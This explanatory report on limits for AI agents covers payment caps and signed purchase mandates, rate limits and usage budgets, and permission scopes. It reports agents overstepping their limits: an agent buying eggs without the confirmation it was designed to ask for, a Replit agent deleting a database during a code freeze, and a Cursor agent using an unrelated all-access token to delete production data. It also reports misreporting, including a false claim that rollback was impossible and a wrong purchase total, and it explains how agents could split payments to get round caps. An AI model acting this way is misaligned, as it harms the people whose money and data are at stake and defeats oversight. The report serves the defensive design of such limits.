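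The court that threw out the 2011 rule found the law ambiguous on whether the CFTC first had to show that limits were necessary. Mondaq's *CFTC Finalizes Rules on Position Limits, Phase VI Margin Requirements* reports that the 2020 rule passed by three votes to two. Dan Berkovitz, who had been counsel to the Senate subcommittee during its Amaranth investigation, voted against it.

The evidence seems strong that a very large holder can distort prices for hours or weeks, but there is much weaker evidence that limits improve prices in ordinary times, when nobody holds 40% of the market. The first point matters more for bounding damage, because a limit only needs to take effect in the rare case when someone tries to build such a position.

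### One venue, and a measure the trader can change

Amaranth's limit failed because it covered only one of the exchanges where the fund could take the same risk. NYMEX tried to fix this in 2007 by requiring traders who wanted an exemption near expiry to disclose their positions on other exchanges. Only two traders had done so when the subcommittee reported. The subcommittee warned that the requirement might drive traders to exchanges that required less disclosure. No exchange can solve this problem alone, so someone with authority over all of them must keep one running total of each trader's positions or, as the SEC suggested for brokers, divide a fixed limit among the exchanges.

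JPMorgan's limit covered the whole bank, but the traders' side of the business could change how the bank measured risk. The analyst who wrote the new model also ran it, entering data by hand into spreadsheets. The bank later found errors, one of which probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices varied. Banks normally run a new model beside the old one for several months, which would have exposed the gap between their estimates.

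The traders also chose the prices used to value their own holdings. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint market prices the losses would have been $593 million. This weakened the advisory loss limits too, because they depended on the reported figures.

A count of contracts is harder to manipulate than a model's estimate of risk, but it misses differences in risk that a model would catch, such as those in Amaranth's bet on the gap between winter and summer prices. Using both makes sense, provided that the people who set the limit also control the measurement and make a new decision about the limit whenever the measure changes.

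## Spending caps on AI agents that buy things

In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked an AI agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which had been released as a preview to subscribers paying $200 a month. It works in its own web browser, moving a cursor and clicking. The NZ Herald republished Fowler's account.

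Fowler typed "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address. Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services, so he entered his passwords. Without thinking about it, he also let the agent use the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

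Operator had paid $31.43: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. OpenAI had designed it to ask the user before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

This safeguard failed because the agent had to trigger it and didn't. The card app's alert came from outside the agent, but only after the payment. Operator also reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. If Fowler had told it to spend no more than $25, an agent checking its own figure would have found the purchase within the limit, whereas his card issuer would have refused the charge under a $25 cap. The right cap was zero, since he had asked only for a search.

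### How a card refuses a payment

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's payment processor sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the card's issuer. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds, a step called authorisation. The money moves later, when the shop submits the final charge.

Authorisation is a natural gate for an agent's spending, and it works like this:

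1. The principal, or a company acting for them, issues a card to the agent and sets its limits. The card is usually virtual, meaning a number with no plastic card.
2. The agent enters the number at a shop's checkout.
3. The shop asks the issuer to authorise the amount.
4. The issuer compares the amount with the purchase cap, adds it to the total already spent in the period, and checks whether the card allows that type of merchant.
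5. If any check fails, the issuer declines the payment. Otherwise it approves the payment and updates the total.

The agent holds only a card number, so it cannot change the limits. The shop supplies the amount that is checked against them, so the limits still work if the agent has misread the page.

The payments company Stripe lets businesses issue cards with these limits. The examples in Stripe's *Spending controls* include a card that works only at car rental agencies, for up to $80 per payment, and an aggregate limit of $3,000 a month across all of one cardholder's cards. Giving the agent a second card does not raise the aggregate limit. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, businesses can also issue single-use cards that stop working after one task, and have their own software approve or decline each payment as it happens.

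A card's limits cover only payments made with that card. If Fowler had given Operator a card capped at $25 but left his own card saved on Instacart, the agent could have paid with the saved one. Limits on merchant type are also coarse, since a card restricted to grocery shops would still have allowed the egg purchase.

### Tokens for a single purchase

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed, replaces the agent's card with a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that works only under stated conditions. The example in the protocol's *Delegate payment* allows one payment of up to $100, to one merchant, for one checkout, before a set time. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes the token single-use and leaves refunds and disputes with the merchant and its payment processor. Stripe's version similarly limits each token to one seller, one currency, one maximum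 amount and one expiry time, according to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*.

This scheme requires a purchase cap. The payment processor Adyen lists the maximum amount, the merchant and the expiry time as required fields. But someone still has to choose a sensible maximum, because the format allows a token for $10,000 as well as one for $100.

The allowance has no field for a limit on total spending across purchases. Ten tokens of $100 each permit $1,000 of spending, and the user has to keep track of the total. This would matter more if the agent could request tokens on its own, but for now a person approves every purchase.

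### Signed instructions with a price ceiling

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It is meant to work even when the user is away, and it replaces a single approval with digitally signed instructions called mandates. An "open" mandate sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms, and a "closed" mandate records one specific purchase.

In one of the protocol's examples, the open mandate allows up to $200 at a single merchant and expires after an hour. The agent finds something for $199 and signs a closed mandate for that amount with its own digital key. It then presents both mandates, and the recipients check that the purchase fits the terms the user approved.

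AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and divides the checks among other parties. The merchant checks the items. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the price and other payment limits, as does the card network if one is involved. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout. All of these checks must run in ordinary, predictable code rather than a language model, and the screen where the user approves the open mandate must not rely on a language model either.

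The available limits include a price range, a list of allowed payees, a date range, a number of repeat purchases and a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* does not require the user to include any of them, but recipients must apply any limit that the mandate contains. A closed mandate, by contrast, must state the amount and the payee.

A price ceiling is easy to check because the two documents contain everything needed. A budget is harder because the recipient must keep track of what the agent has already spent. AP2 requires that the new amount plus all earlier amounts under the same mandate not exceed the budget. FARIGATE, one product that checks these mandates, records budgets but does not yet enforce them, according to its documentation page *What your agent platform must present*. Until it does, a budget checked only by FARIGATE cannot stop a purchase, just as Knight Capital's written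 $2 million limit could not stop orders because it was never connected to them.

AP2 also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until the recipient has rejected the previous one, to prevent the agent from approving several purchases under one instruction. This rule depends on compliance by the agent, which the protocol treats as untrusted, so a credential provider would be wise to keep its own record of used mandates.

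Confusion over units can also make a limit fail. AP2 defines the price ceiling in cents, and $200 appears as 20000 in its full example. But a shorter example sets the ceiling at 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars, and the sample budget is 1000.00. A checker that read 20000 as dollars would allow a purchase 100 times larger than the user intended. Citigroup's trader made the same type of mistake by typing a dollar value into a box for index units.

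AP2 covers only some shops. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for online checkouts that can carry AP2 mandates, applies them only if both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* then requires the checkout to fail if the agent tries to complete it without the mandates. At a shop that does not support AP2, an agent with access to a saved card could pay in the usual way.

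### Mastercard, Visa and what is in use

Mastercard developed its own scheme, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), with Google and made it compatible with AP2. A user can approve an exact purchase or give the agent an instruction, such as to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 at a named shop. The instruction is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, while the agent's signature on a purchase is valid for about five minutes. Software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so a racket of the wrong size would pass.

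The scheme is still a version 0.1 draft. A draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, includes budgets and repeat purchases among its payment limits. In March 2026, Mastercard promised to build the scheme into its Agent Pay service "in the coming months". ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by a company that sells payment tools for agents, describes a trial with the bank Santander, completed that month, as the first live demonstration of the whole process. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard also completed agent-led transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April.

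A group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, is writing common rules for agents' payments. Members from Visa and Mastercard jointly chair the group. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the work in April, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as its starting point. In August, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described standardisation as continuing.

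Developers can also reach Visa through intermediaries. Nevermined, a company that handles payments for agents, offers a Visa option that requires the consumer's prompt. All its authorisations have an expiry date and a limit on total spending, and users can add a maximum number of payments.

| Scheme | Main limits | Compulsory limits | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's cards for agents | Per payment, per period, merchant type | The business chooses | Card issuer, at authorisation | Private preview in August 2026, according to Nevermined |
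| Agentic Commerce Protocol | One payment, one merchant | Maximum amount, merchant, expiry | Payment processor | Published, with instructions from OpenAI and Adyen |
| AP2 | Price, budget, payees, dates, repeat purchases | None | Credential provider and card network; merchant for items | Version 0.2, now with the FIDO Alliance |
| Verifiable Intent | Price, budget, payees, repeat purchases | The user chooses | Card network and merchant | Draft 0.1, after a pilot and early transactions |

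### A $200 purchase cap and a $1,000 weekly cap

Suppose an office manager gives a purchasing agent a card that allows $200 per purchase and $1,000 per week, and the issuer checks both limits at authorisation. The table shows four ways the agent might spend the money.

| What the agent tries | $200 purchase cap | $1,000 weekly cap | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $650 printer in one payment | Refuses | Not needed | $0 |
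| The same printer in four payments of $162.50 | Allows | Allows | $650 |
| 33 subscriptions at $30 a month | Allows | Allows | $990 in the first week, $11,880 over a year |
| Five orders authorised at $195 each, with final charges of $225 | Allows | Allows, if it counts authorised sums | $1,125 |

The purchase cap works as intended on the single large payment. If the office really needs the printer, a person can buy it.

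An agent can get around the purchase cap by splitting the payment. Even an agent that isn't malicious might do this if it treats a declined payment as an obstacle and looks for another way to complete its task. The weekly cap would then stop it after five payments of $200. The manager could also cap the number of payments to one shop, so that the second or third instalment needs a person's approval.

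If the issuer resets the weekly total at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend $1,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $1,000 ten minutes later. A rolling total over the past seven days prevents this. The issuer must also include the new payment when it checks the total, as AP2 does. Otherwise it will repeat the mistake of the bond-trading firm that blocked customers only after an order had broken the limit.

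A $1,000 weekly cap can also apply to each payee separately, in which case three payees could receive $3,000 between them. The payments company Dakota offers both types of cap and warns that confusing them is the most common way customers authorise more spending than they intended.

Subscriptions are a larger gap, because the caps count payments but not commitments. Brokers must count an order as soon as it enters the market, but a card issuer sees only this month's $30 charge. A limit on repeat charges would help, such as the 12 monthly payments allowed in AP2's example. A single-use card would refuse the second charge, but the shop may still claim that the customer owes the money. Unwanted subscriptions are a real risk, since Instacart offered Operator a paid membership during the egg purchase, though Operator declined it.

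In the last case, the final charge exceeds the amount the issuer approved. Shops sometimes authorise an estimate and charge the final price later, for example when a restaurant adds a tip. If card rules let the shop collect the extra $30, every $225 charge breaks the $200 cap after the issuer's only check. The weekly cap can still work if the issuer replaces each estimate with the final charge in the weekly total. After four orders the total would be $900, and the issuer would refuse the fifth because another $195 would bring it to $1,095.

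The manager can allow for this by setting the purchase cap lower. If final charges can be up to 20% above the authorised amount, a cap of $166 keeps them under $200. A token avoids the problem if its maximum applies to the final charge, as Adyen's description suggests. The manager also needs to allow for fees. Dakota counts its customers' fees towards the cap, so a $100 payment with a $10 fee uses $110 of the cap.

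An agent can't safely rely on checking its remaining budget before it pays. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* warns that the check doesn't reserve any money, so another payment may use it first. The payment system therefore has to enforce the cap when it authorizes each payment.

A weekly cap limits the rate of spending but not the total, so an agent capped at $1,000 a week can spend $52,000 a year if nobody checks the account. An expiry date limits the total. With the same cap applied on a rolling basis, a 30-day authorisation allows at most $5,000, in payments on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29. None of these caps covers the agent's bills for computing and model use while it shops.

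### Agents that grant refunds and credits

A customer-service agent that can issue refunds also spends its principal's money, but at the customers' request. Some customers will be mistaken and some will try to trick the agent, so the limits have to hold even when the agent believes a false story.

Suppose an online shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without approval. If a customer finds a story that persuades the agent and 500 people use it to collect $50 each, the shop loses $25,000 even though every refund is within the limit. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop the losses after 40 such refunds that day. The shop also needs a running total for each order, or the agent could refund a $120 order in three $40 payments without approval. A total for each customer helps too, though people can open several accounts, as traders did before regulators began adding accounts together.

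For an ordinary refund, the payment system can refuse to return more than the customer paid. Store credits and discount codes have no such limit, so the shop has to set one. The shop should count each credit against that limit at face value when the agent issues it, not when the customer spends it.

These ceilings can be much tighter than a trading firm's limits because a delay usually does little harm. When the agent reaches its ceiling, it can pass the request to staff, and the customer gets the money a day later. The main burden on the shop is the extra staff time. A surge of requests above the ceiling is a useful sign that something has gone wrong.

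A cap on payments does not limit what an agent promises. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. If an agent promises a customer a $900 refund in writing, the company could have to pay it even if the payment system blocks the transfer. To cap this exposure, the company has to check promises before they are sent, for example by having the agent send offers only through a form that checks the amount.

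### Unwanted purchases within the cap

The egg purchase would have fallen within both caps in the office example. ATXP points out more generally that an agent with a spending limit and no other restriction can spend up to the limit on anything.

Fowler's other tests suggest how such purchases happen. He asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The plan cost $13 less than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. If it had been able to switch plans by itself, it could have signed him up for a deal that it had misread and he didn't understand, at a price well under $200. When Fowler asked for the full cost, Operator gave the right total and added that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

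One journalist's week of testing cannot show how often agents buy the wrong thing. But OpenAI's statement implied that Operator had skipped a confirmation at least one other time besides the egg purchase. Yash Kumar, who worked on the product, told AARP, the US organisation for older people, that it could do many things but "fails miserably at a lot of things".

The remedy is to limit what the agent buys as well as how much it spends. An AP2 mandate can list acceptable items and quantities. In the protocol's example, the user allows one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and one pair of socks, so the merchant must refuse a basket with both styles of shoe. This works for a known product, but such a list is hard to write for "a birthday present for my sister".

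The agent also drafts the mandate, based on its own understanding of the request. Under AP2, it repeats that understanding back to the user, who then approves the terms, for example with a fingerprint. A user who reads the terms carefully will catch a misunderstanding, but others may miss it, as Citigroup's trader did when clicking "OK" on a window that showed the wrong total. If the merchant is unsure about the request, it can bring the user back to confirm the purchase.

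A signed mandate may make an unwanted purchase harder to undo. AP2 keeps the mandates as evidence for disputes but leaves others to resolve them. If an agent bought the wrong racket from an approved shop and within the price ceiling, the signed record would show that the purchase met the customer's terms. The cap would still have limited the loss, but the customer might recover less of it than Fowler could hope to recover from a purchase he never approved.

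## Rate limits and usage budgets on AI agents caught in loops

Card limits cap what an agent buys, but running the agent also costs money. Its principal pays an AI company for each model request and may pay for servers the agent rents, and the bill often arrives afterward. An agent caught in a loop repeats these requests and rentals without getting closer to finishing its task. In 2026, one looping agent ran up about $50,000 in under an hour, and another ran up $6,531 in a day.

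### An accounting agent that kept trying

The larger bill comes from a case study in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The case involved no attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that the agent made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions. An API call is a request from one program to another, and many online services charge for each one.

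*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that got caught in a loop while resolving anomalies in a global financial-services company's accounts. The agent came across a corrupted blank value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more paid calls each time.

Churchill, whose firm runs agents unattended, argues that an agent should stop at an error it can't resolve and pass the problem to a person. That is sensible, but it only works if the agent recognises that it is stuck, and an agent in a loop may not. So something outside the agent has to track its calls or spending.

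### A $6,531 bill for scanning a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent that asked to join on 9 May 2026 so that it could index the network. The agent said its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories, and its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire the following week. The operator had apparently limited what the agent could write and how long it could use AWS, but not how much it could spend there.

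According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five large servers and other equipment to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, and each run created another copy of the whole system. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Outsiders may have added to the bill, since Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's AWS traffic. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but that change alone would leave the next agent just as free to spend.

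### What a rate limit would have done

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket. For example, a bucket might hold up to 300 permits and gain five more every second. Each call uses one permit, and the service refuses calls while the bucket is empty. In any period of *t* seconds, a customer can make at most 300 + 5*t* calls. This allows a short burst but limits the long-run rate to 300 calls a minute. Engineers call the permits tokens, but they are unrelated to the fragments of text, also called tokens, that AI models process.

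The accounting agent averaged about 250 calls a minute over the hour, so this bucket would have refilled faster than the agent emptied it. The limit would have allowed up to 18,300 calls in the hour, at a cost of $61,000 at the agent's average of $3.33 per call. If the loop lasted only 45 minutes, the agent made about 333 calls a minute, and the limit would have blocked some of them but still allowed 13,800, at a cost of $46,000.

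A limit of 20 calls a minute would have cut the first hour's cost to about $4,000, but the bill would have kept growing at that pace until someone noticed. The limit would also slow useful work. Processing 15,000 invoices at one cent each costs only $150, but at 20 calls a minute it takes twelve and a half hours.

Churchill suggests that a rate cap could have stopped the agent at around its 200th call. An ordinary rate limit only pauses an agent, so the cap would have to shut it down until a person restarts it, as the EU's throttles on repeated executions do to trading strategies.

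Providers set rate limits mainly to protect their servers from overload and to share capacity among customers, much as exchanges limit the number of messages they accept. The number of calls per minute is a good measure of server load but not of waste, because a useless call loads the server as much as a useful one.

Some providers also limit text tokens per minute, which track cost more closely. If the accounting agent had used a model that costs $5 per million tokens, its average call would have used about 667,000 tokens. A limit of 10 million tokens a minute would then have held the agent to 15 calls a minute, or $3,000 an hour. But prices vary between models, and this limit does not cap total spending either.

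Slow loops can be expensive too. An AI model does not retain earlier calls, so an agent normally resends the history of its work each time, and each call costs more than the one before. SC Media quotes an estimate from OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, that the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the 100th turn. If the cost rises evenly, doubling a session's length quadruples its total cost, from about $25 for 100 turns to about $100 for 200. OWASP warns that many such sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars without any single request triggering a rate limit.

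### How a budget stops the loop

A usage budget limits the total an agent can spend on services, in money or tokens. At $3.33 a call, a $500 budget would have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. The early calls may have cost less than the later ones, in which case the agent would have made more calls before reaching $500.

Budgets also limit the damage from stolen access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who used stolen API keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. That is about $2 per call and over 1,000 calls a minute. The 300-a-minute limit would have allowed nearly 30% of those calls, costing about $290,000. A $500 budget on the stolen keys would have stopped the thief in about 15 seconds.

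METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost about $600,000 of credits to a thief over three weeks in 2026. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on a key. Its staff did not notice the theft because they routinely ran tests that used large numbers of tokens. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not have to pay the bill. A budget for each key would have limited the loss without anyone having to tell the thief's calls from the researchers'.

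### Late and inaccurate meters

The calculation for the accounting agent assumes that the gate counts the cost of each call before it allows the call. If the gate learns of charges late, the agent keeps spending in the meantime, and the overspend is roughly the rate of spending times the delay. The accounting agent spent about $833 a minute, which gives these results for a $500 budget:

| Delay before the gate counts a charge | Total spent |
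|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| 1 minute | About $1,300 |
| 10 minutes | About $8,800 |
| 24 hours | $50,000, the whole loss |

Even a gate with no delay cannot calculate the exact cost of a call until the model has finished, because the provider charges for the text the model writes as well as the text it reads. If an agent has 50 calls in progress when its budget runs out, those calls could cost another $167. The gate can prevent this by setting aside the maximum cost of each call, then replacing it with the actual cost. Brokers count orders toward exposure limits before the orders execute for the same reason.

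AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours late, according to InfoQ. AWS Budgets, which can send alerts or automatically restrict an account, uses the same data. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Thieves took its access keys and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in a single day. A budget that relies on day-old figures could have missed all of it.

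The figures can also be wrong. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) reported that a pricing error in AWS's estimates sent many customers alarming bills in July 2026. One customer, whose monthly bill had never exceeded $0.02, received an alert for $1.5 billion. AWS paused its bill estimates while it fixed the problem. If a customer had set its systems to shut down when the estimate passed a threshold, the error could have shut them down needlessly. This is a reason to count usage separately at the gate, where the customer can check the prices.

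### Which settings stop requests

Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) compares the spending controls that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their documentation. OpenAI's spend alerts notify a team when its monthly spending reaches a threshold, but they do not stop requests. To stop requests, the team has to switch on a hard limit for the project, OpenAI's unit for dividing up a customer's work. Requests then fail once the spending OpenAI has tracked reaches the limit, so the limit's accuracy depends on how quickly OpenAI tracks spending.

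Anthropic lets an organisation set a monthly limit on its total spending and lower limits for individual workspaces. When spending reaches a limit, requests fail with a message that shows when access will resume. A customer can't set a limit on the default workspace, so only the organisation's limit covers an agent that runs there.

| Setting | What happens at the threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
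| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification | Requests continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | Requests fail | The customer has to switch it on |
| Anthropic spend limit | Requests fail | Not available for the default workspace |
| AWS Budgets alert | Sends a notification | Data up to 24 hours late |
| AWS Budgets action | Restricts the account | Data up to 24 hours late |

An alert, like the monitor at Knight Capital, cannot stop anything, so it helps only when spending rises slowly. The DN42 agent's bill grew by about $270 an hour, so a person who received an accurate alert within ten minutes could have prevented most of the charges. In the same ten minutes, the accounting agent would have spent more than $8,000.

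A hard limit that suits a whole company may be too loose for one agent. With a monthly limit of $10,000, the accounting agent would have spent it all in 12 minutes, and every other agent sharing that limit would have stopped too, possibly for weeks. Guildwise HQ recommends a separate project or workspace for each agent's role, with a limit based on its measured spending during a trial period. A limit on each task would be tighter still, since an agent that normally spends $5 on a task rarely needs $500.

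Small mistakes in the settings can defeat these controls. Anthropic's programming interface states limits in cents, as AP2 does, so a manager who confuses the units can set a limit 100 times too high or too low. Guildwise HQ suggests testing a limit by setting it very low, running an agent, and checking that it halts.

The agent's software also has to handle refused requests correctly. Programs often wait and retry after an error, which is the right response to a temporary overload. But once the agent reaches a spending limit, every retry fails until the limit resets or someone raises it. Anthropic uses one error code for a limit that the customer set and another for the cap on the customer's account tier, so software that checks for only one code may keep retrying. Guildwise HQ recommends that the software instead save its work, stop, and notify whoever is responsible for the agent.

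### Automatic top-ups

Some providers sell credit in advance and stop the service when it runs out, so the balance works like a budget. Automatic top-ups remove that protection. If a team had bought $500 of credit and arranged to buy another $500 whenever the balance fell below $100, the accounting agent would have triggered a top-up about every 36 seconds, or roughly 100 over the whole loop.

Top-ups are useful for services that must not stop when a payment is late. The team can keep them and still have a budget by capping their number or total value each month. With two top-ups allowed, an agent could spend at most $1,500. If the provider offers no such cap, the team can pay with a card that has a spending limit.

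### Step limits and depth limits

A step limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in one run. A limit of 100 calls would have stopped the accounting agent after 24 seconds, at a cost of about $333. Step limits are easy to enforce because the gate only has to count actions, without using prices. But the same limit can allow very different amounts of spending, depending on the cost of each call. PolicyLayer, which sells software that checks agents' tool calls, gives the example of a 500-call cap per session. That cap allows $10 at $0.02 a call, but $1,667 at the accounting agent's average cost per call.

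PolicyLayer applies the cap in a proxy, a separate program that every tool call must pass through, so the limit holds even if the agent is badly configured. But a per-session limit resets with each new session. If a scheduler restarts a failed task every few minutes, the agent gets another 500 calls each time, so the principal also needs a daily budget across all sessions.

A depth limit restricts how many levels of follow-up tasks an agent can create. Suppose an agent makes one call to research a topic, finds ten related topics, and does the same for each of those. With three levels of follow-ups, it makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls. Stopping after two levels cuts this to 111. But a depth limit does not cap the number of tasks at each level, so a web page with 500 related topics could still lead to 500 calls. It would also miss an agent that retries the same task without creating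 new ones.

SC Media reported a 2026 experiment in which the security company Forcepoint simulated this kind of spread. A research agent read a source that an attacker had designed to keep suggesting more topics. Without limits on its calls or depth, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. Another agent, which had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker (software that stops a run when it detects an unusual spread of tasks), made one call at a cost of $0.02.

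The simulation illustrates the mechanism but can't show how much these controls save in practice. Forcepoint chose the price per call and ended the unprotected run at 500 calls, so the $10 figure reflects those choices. It simulated the lookup instead of using a real website, and said it had not seen this attack in the real world. The protected agent had all three controls, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. An agent that stops after one call has also done very little research. A more useful test would measure how often the same limits interrupt an agent working on honest sources.

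### Servers that keep charging

Limits on calls would have done little to stop the DN42 agent, because a single request can create several expensive servers. Each server costs money every hour until someone deletes it. A budget for the agent's use of AI models would not have included these charges, and switching off the agent would not by itself have shut down the servers.

A gate can deal with this by counting the full cost of a server when the agent asks for it. If a server costs $2 an hour and the agent's key expires in seven days, the gate would count $336 towards the budget. With a $500 budget, it would allow one such server and refuse a second. This works only if something also deletes the server after seven days, since the server isn't deleted when the key expires.

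A simpler approach is to restrict which servers the agent can rent. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends rules that block expensive server types across an account, because an agent "that can only launch small instances caps its own damage". This works like a cap on order size, but an agent that repeats its set-up template could still create hundreds of small servers. The account also needs a limit on how many servers can run at once, which would act as a position limit.

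Schmidt also recommends alerts based on AWS's log of actions. The log records a request for a new server within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. Such an alert would probably have reached the DN42 operator before the bill grew large, though someone would still have had to act on it.

Runaway bills seem to be a small share of the harm that agents cause. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a review of agent failures by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents with real damage. The text classifies 19 of these as financial harm, which includes trading losses as well as runaway bills, but the chart shows only 10. Deletion and destroyed code account for 65 in the text and 69 in the chart. A budget would have prevented few of those, because a deletion costs almost nothing to run.

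## Permission scopes: coding agents that deleted production data

A permission scope, the list of what a credential allows, is the limit that can prevent a deletion. Coding agents deleted live databases at one small company in July 2025 and at another in April 2026. Both agents had access that allowed the deletion, despite written instructions that should have prevented it.

Programmers call the live system that customers use "production". They usually test changes on a separate copy, called a development or staging environment, where a mistake does little harm.

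### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's description. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, spent nine days using it to build an app that held records on executives and companies. He imposed a code freeze, telling the agent not to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that the project's instruction file also ruled out changes "without explicit permission".

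According to Tianzhou, at 4:26 a.m. the agent got empty results from some database queries and ran a command that deleted every table. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The command reached live data because Replit gave the app one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin's team had not realised. SaaStr found that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only a written instruction to the agent.

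The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. According to Replit's documentation, the agent currently cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Its changes reach production only when the user publishes a new version of the app, at which point Replit applies any changes the agent made to the development database's structure to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The data's safety then depends on the user reading the prompts, because if the agent has renamed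 a column and the user does not confirm the new name when asked, the column's data is lost.

### PocketOS, April 2026

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes in detail what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

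The agent needed an access token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had acted, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced it afterwards. The evidence of what it did is much stronger, because Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) gives the same request.

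Railway's staff disagreed with Crane, who wrote that nobody could restrict the company's tokens. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to choose.

On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" elsewhere, though the deletion had made them look unavailable. The remaining loss was therefore about two days of disruption and the work of sorting out the records.

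Railway's website had long given customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly through its API took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume this way, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent (support thread *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to its API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups.

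### An instruction not to act and a credential that cannot act

| | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No changes without permission | No destructive commands unless the user asks |
| Access | The only database, including live data | Everything in the Railway account |
| Action | One command, which deleted every table | One request, which deleted the database and its backups |
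| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data | Railway restored the data two days later |
| Main change afterwards | The agent cannot write to the production database | Users can undo a deletion for 48 hours |

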